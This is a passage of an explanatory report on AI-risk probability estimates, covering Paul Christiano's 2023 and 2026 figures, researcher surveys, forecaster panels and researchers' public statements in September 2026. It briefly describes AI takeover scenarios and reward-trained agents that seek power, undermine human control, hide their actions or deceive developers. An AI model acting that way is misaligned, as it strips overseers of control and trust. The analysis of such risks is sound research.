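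The plan depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it. If they can't, an AI could give them a convincing but flawed method, which they would use to train the next system. The plan also depends on companies taking the time to check. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He could therefore become more confident that alignment is solvable without reducing his p(doom) by as much, because companies may not use the solution.

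### Christiano's breakdown of April 2023

Christiano published a detailed set of estimates in April 2023, after people misinterpreted some numbers he had given on a podcast. Several of his categories overlap. Regrouped so that each outcome appears only once, they come to this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
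| AI does not take over, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| AI does not take over and most humans survive, but humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The figures cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The first two rows add up to Christiano's 22% for AI takeover, which he divided into 15% for takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for takeover by even smarter AI that those systems build later. Most humans die in the first and third rows, which total 20%. The first four rows make up his 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. The fourth row's 15% includes a permanent dystopia and humanity "driving ourselves crazy".

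Journalists could therefore find both 20% and 50% in what Christiano said. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, comes from the podcast, where Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. In his written breakdown, he gave that event only 11%. Al-Sibai also quotes him as saying there might be a 50/50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. That figure is close to his 46% and includes futures in which most people live.

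Christiano warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Taken literally, that would leave about three choices, such as 10, 20 and 50, instead of the nine that one significant figure allows. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Adding his percentages shows how his categories fit together, but the difference between 20% and 22% is not meaningful.

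He had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be. He didn't know whether AI systems would learn to deceive their developers, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much useful research AI could do before it became capable of taking over. Fortune reported that he expected the danger to come after people had "deployed a lot of AI everywhere", when AI systems would win if they all turned on us.

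Christiano's 2023 figures also take into account people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. In the comments on his post, he said that his 15% probability of a takeover by AI built by humans would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one.

### Christiano's figures in 2026

In October 2023 Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance that it would exist by 2040. By 2026 he expected the danger much sooner and thought that superintelligence might be less than a year away.

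He gave two new numbers in September in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described both as all-things-considered estimates. If humanity keeps control through the first year, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the next two.

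One of Christiano's two reasons is that AI may soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted this could be possible within 18 months, and he thought it might take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which then find further improvements. The process could stall if discoveries become harder to find or computing power runs short, and he calls the evidence very uncertain. But if it doesn't stall, he thinks the first six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

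The other reason is that companies train AI agents by rewarding success, which teaches the agents to get as much reward as they can. Christiano had long thought this training could, in theory, lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He now thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

In November Christiano used stronger language in the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto that Hinton organises. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems being in control, so that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military alone. Christiano said that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

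Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, puts the coin-flip chance of a takeover within "the next year or so". Three years is much more plausible, because days later Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and he could hardly expect a takeover to be more likely than that. Wilkins also quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" for AI disrupting normal life within a year, which is a broader event than takeover because it includes collateral damage.

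His most widely reported claim was that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room will die, which Gibbs (2026) used in the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The claim means only that AI is a more likely cause of death than any other single cause, though it sounds like a probability above 50%. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If an AI accident has probability *a*, cancer's share falls to 0.25 × (1 − *a*), and AI becomes the more likely cause once *a* exceeds 20%.

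On 16 November, Christiano discussed the next year again with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says the risk of takeover is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers move ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

| Date | Event | Period | Assumption about development | Figure |
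|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts at prevention | 22% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | As fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Some chance of slowing down | Nearer 10% than 1% |
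| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Full speed | Significantly more than 10% |

Subtracting the 2023 figure from one of the 2026 figures makes no sense, because the ten years in the 2023 breakdown begin when people build powerful AI, while the one and three years in 2026 begin on the day Christiano was speaking. His 15% over three years is lower than his 22% from 2023, but this doesn't mean he is less worried. If he still believed in a 22% risk from powerful AI and saw a 68% chance that the danger would come within three years, he would say 15%, because 0.68 × 0.22 is about 0.15. He might also have become more pessimistic about alignment and still expect some of the danger to come after those three years. The 46% is even less comparable, because it includes ruined futures in which AI never takes over.

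His two figures for a single year are much more comparable. Both cover the loss of human control and allow for some slowing down, and their periods begin about two months apart. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two developments had affected his view. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR, which measures AI capabilities, had published new findings on the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing.

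Even so, the rise from 4% to 10% may be smaller than it looks, because the later figure was only "more like 10% than 1%". The September figure of 4% already fit that description in terms of ratios, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is two and a half times 4%. Christiano has probably raised his estimate, since he told Patel that the possibility of very powerful AI arriving very soon had been on his mind especially "over the last few weeks". But his estimates have only half a significant figure of precision, so he could have given both answers without changing his mind.

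## How typical these figures are: surveys and the statements of autumn 2026

People usually get onto the public lists by saying something memorable about doom, so the lists are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think. The typical answer in the best-known survey of the field was about 5%, which is at most half of Hinton's figure and a quarter of Bengio's, but hundreds of times the figure listed for LeCun.

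### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses answered, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

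Each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. About half estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others got the same question limited to the next 100 years, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The rest considered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

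The means are about three times the medians on the first two wordings because answers can't go below 0%, but some are far above 5%. Suppose nine researchers say 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%, while the mean is 16.2%. Without the person who said 80%, the mean would halve to about 8%, but the median would fall only to 4%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, though it doesn't show how many are much more worried. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

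The 10% median for loss of control is odd, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have produced groups with similar views. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The change of wording moved the forecast by almost 70 years, so the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

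Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The objection has some merit, since people who have never thought about a risk seldom answer 0.01%, and some may have written 5% to mean "very unlikely". But that is a less convincing explanation for the large share who said 10% or more.

The low response rate is a more obvious worry, since people who fear AI might be more likely to fill in a survey about it. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a Harvard event on existential risk from AI asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

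AI Impacts took more care to avoid this. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Some researchers may also have skipped the survey for reasons related to their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this could be true of about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks the share is probably smaller and that even 10% would have little effect. The effect depends on what those people think. Ten per cent of non-respondents is about 1,570 people, and if all of them would have answered close to zero, the true median would be the answer now at about the 22nd percentile, which could well be below 5%.

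### Other surveys of researchers

A University College London team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found them more optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the top concern. The response rate was only 4%.

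These results are compatible with a median of 5% for extinction, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements rather than asking for probabilities. Of the respondents, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

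Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool that we can always switch off and those who expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own. LeCun and Yudkowsky, respectively, hold strong versions of these views. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In his survey, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea Russell illustrated with his coffee robot, and those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated.

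The correlation was weak, however, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field tested the effect of reading by giving each person one of four short passages at random. Opinions barely changed, even among people who read a vivid warning. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the view that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

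By late 2026, more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This doesn't imply that their p(doom) figures are high. A researcher who gives 3% might still want to slow down, while one who gives 30% might oppose a slowdown if they expect a less careful developer to take the lead.

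### What forecasters think

AI researchers are not experts on forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions. The 169 participants estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3% among specialists in AI risk and about 0.4% among superforecasters. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the highest median of any group was 4.75%, from experts on existential risk in general.

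Neither group is an ideal judge. People who specialise in AI risk often chose the subject because it already worried them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, most of which didn't involve anything as unusual as superintelligence. The Metaculus forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

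The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
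|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts therefore see five times as much risk this century if progress is rapid. Much of the disagreement about p(doom) could come from disagreement about how soon AI will surpass people. Someone who became convinced of rapid progress could go from 2% to 10% without changing their mind about alignment. The figures for extinction alone would be lower, because a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest alive.

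Superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than the experts or the public did. Their median was 70% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, against 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Their low figures in the tournament may reflect doubt that a disaster would go as far as extinction rather than a belief that AI is safe.

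### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

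Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed with a figure of at least 10% for extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50%, assuming that someone creates superintelligence.

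A figure of 10% was not unusual in itself, since well over a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey had given at least that much. Hubinger's view was more extreme because he meant the death of everyone within ten years, whereas the survey also counted permanent disempowerment and allowed at least a century. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 5% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

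A wave of alarming statements may mean that researchers have become more frightened, but it can also come from researchers deciding to say publicly what they already thought. If 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers privately put the risk above 10%, and the number who say so publicly rises from one to ten, the public hears ten times as many warnings even though nobody's belief has changed.

Coxon's own account supports this explanation. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Concern was also widespread before he resigned. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI research. They warned that AI might advance beyond our ability to control it but gave no probabilities.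 The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved an early copy of the list, in which 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous. If nearly a quarter were unwilling to sign that statement by name, many more may have been unwilling to state a p(doom) figure publicly.

The best evidence of a change in belief would come from asking the same people the same question twice. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already gone from about 20% to more than 80% some years earlier. His odds rose by a factor of about sixteen, from 1:4 to 4:1, which very probably reflects a real change of mind unless he also changed what he counted as doom. Aaronson's move from 2% to 5–50% is harder to interpret because his two figures cover different outcomes. Christiano became more worried mainly because he expects powerful AI sooner.

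Other people's figures hardly changed. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) reports that Hinton repeated his 10–20% on CNN in August 2026. LeCun still considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both 2016 and 2023, even though researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. It surveyed researchers again in 2024, but the *FAQ* lists those results only as "coming soon", so the published rounds can't show whether opinion shifted after 2023. The statements of September 2026 are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they are little help in estimating how many.

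### The objection that nobody has a track record

Hubinger's figure drew two criticisms within a week. Shendruk, a data journalist, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". There are no past cases to count, so she thinks people believe the number only because of who says it. Gold, a software engineer, added in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that journalists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without making up a number.

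They are right that Hubinger's job makes the number seem more authoritative. Working on alignment gives him unusual knowledge of how today's models misbehave, but not practice at predicting catastrophes. Shendruk is also right that averaging many guesses can't fix this. Averaging mostly cancels out unrelated mistakes, but if everyone makes the same mistake, perhaps because they have read the same arguments, the average will be wrong by the full amount.

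But someone who leaves out the number is still guessing. Gold himself writes that AI "of course" poses serious risks, which is also a judgement about how likely they are. His readers can't tell whether he means 0.1% or 20%, and those would justify very different policies. Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone is just as vague. AI Impacts similarly argues that governments are betting on a guess about the future whether they regulate a technology or rush it.

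Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Because Hubinger gave a figure, an event and a deadline, readers can compare his view with the panel's and see that his is far more pessimistic. But the deadline is easy to misread. Shendruk quotes him correctly, then describes his figure as the chance of extinction by 2030, which was closer to Coxon's deadline. If the risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

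Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. He objects to announcing them to a public that will mistake them for measurements. A researcher could avoid most of that confusion by calling the figure a personal guess and giving the reasons for it. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but his sentence about what "we" believe made the figure sound like his colleagues' considered view.

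Forecasters can build a track record on questions that are settled sooner. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and even odds that the first would come by 2035 if one happens in that period. Together, those figures imply roughly a 31% chance by 2035, which people will be able to check against events. Epoch AI, a research group, has already checked a set of forecasts about AI progress in 2025. Three quarters of the forecasters had given more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, and their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. That accuracy is a reason to take their views on the speed of progress seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right about whether AI will turn on us.
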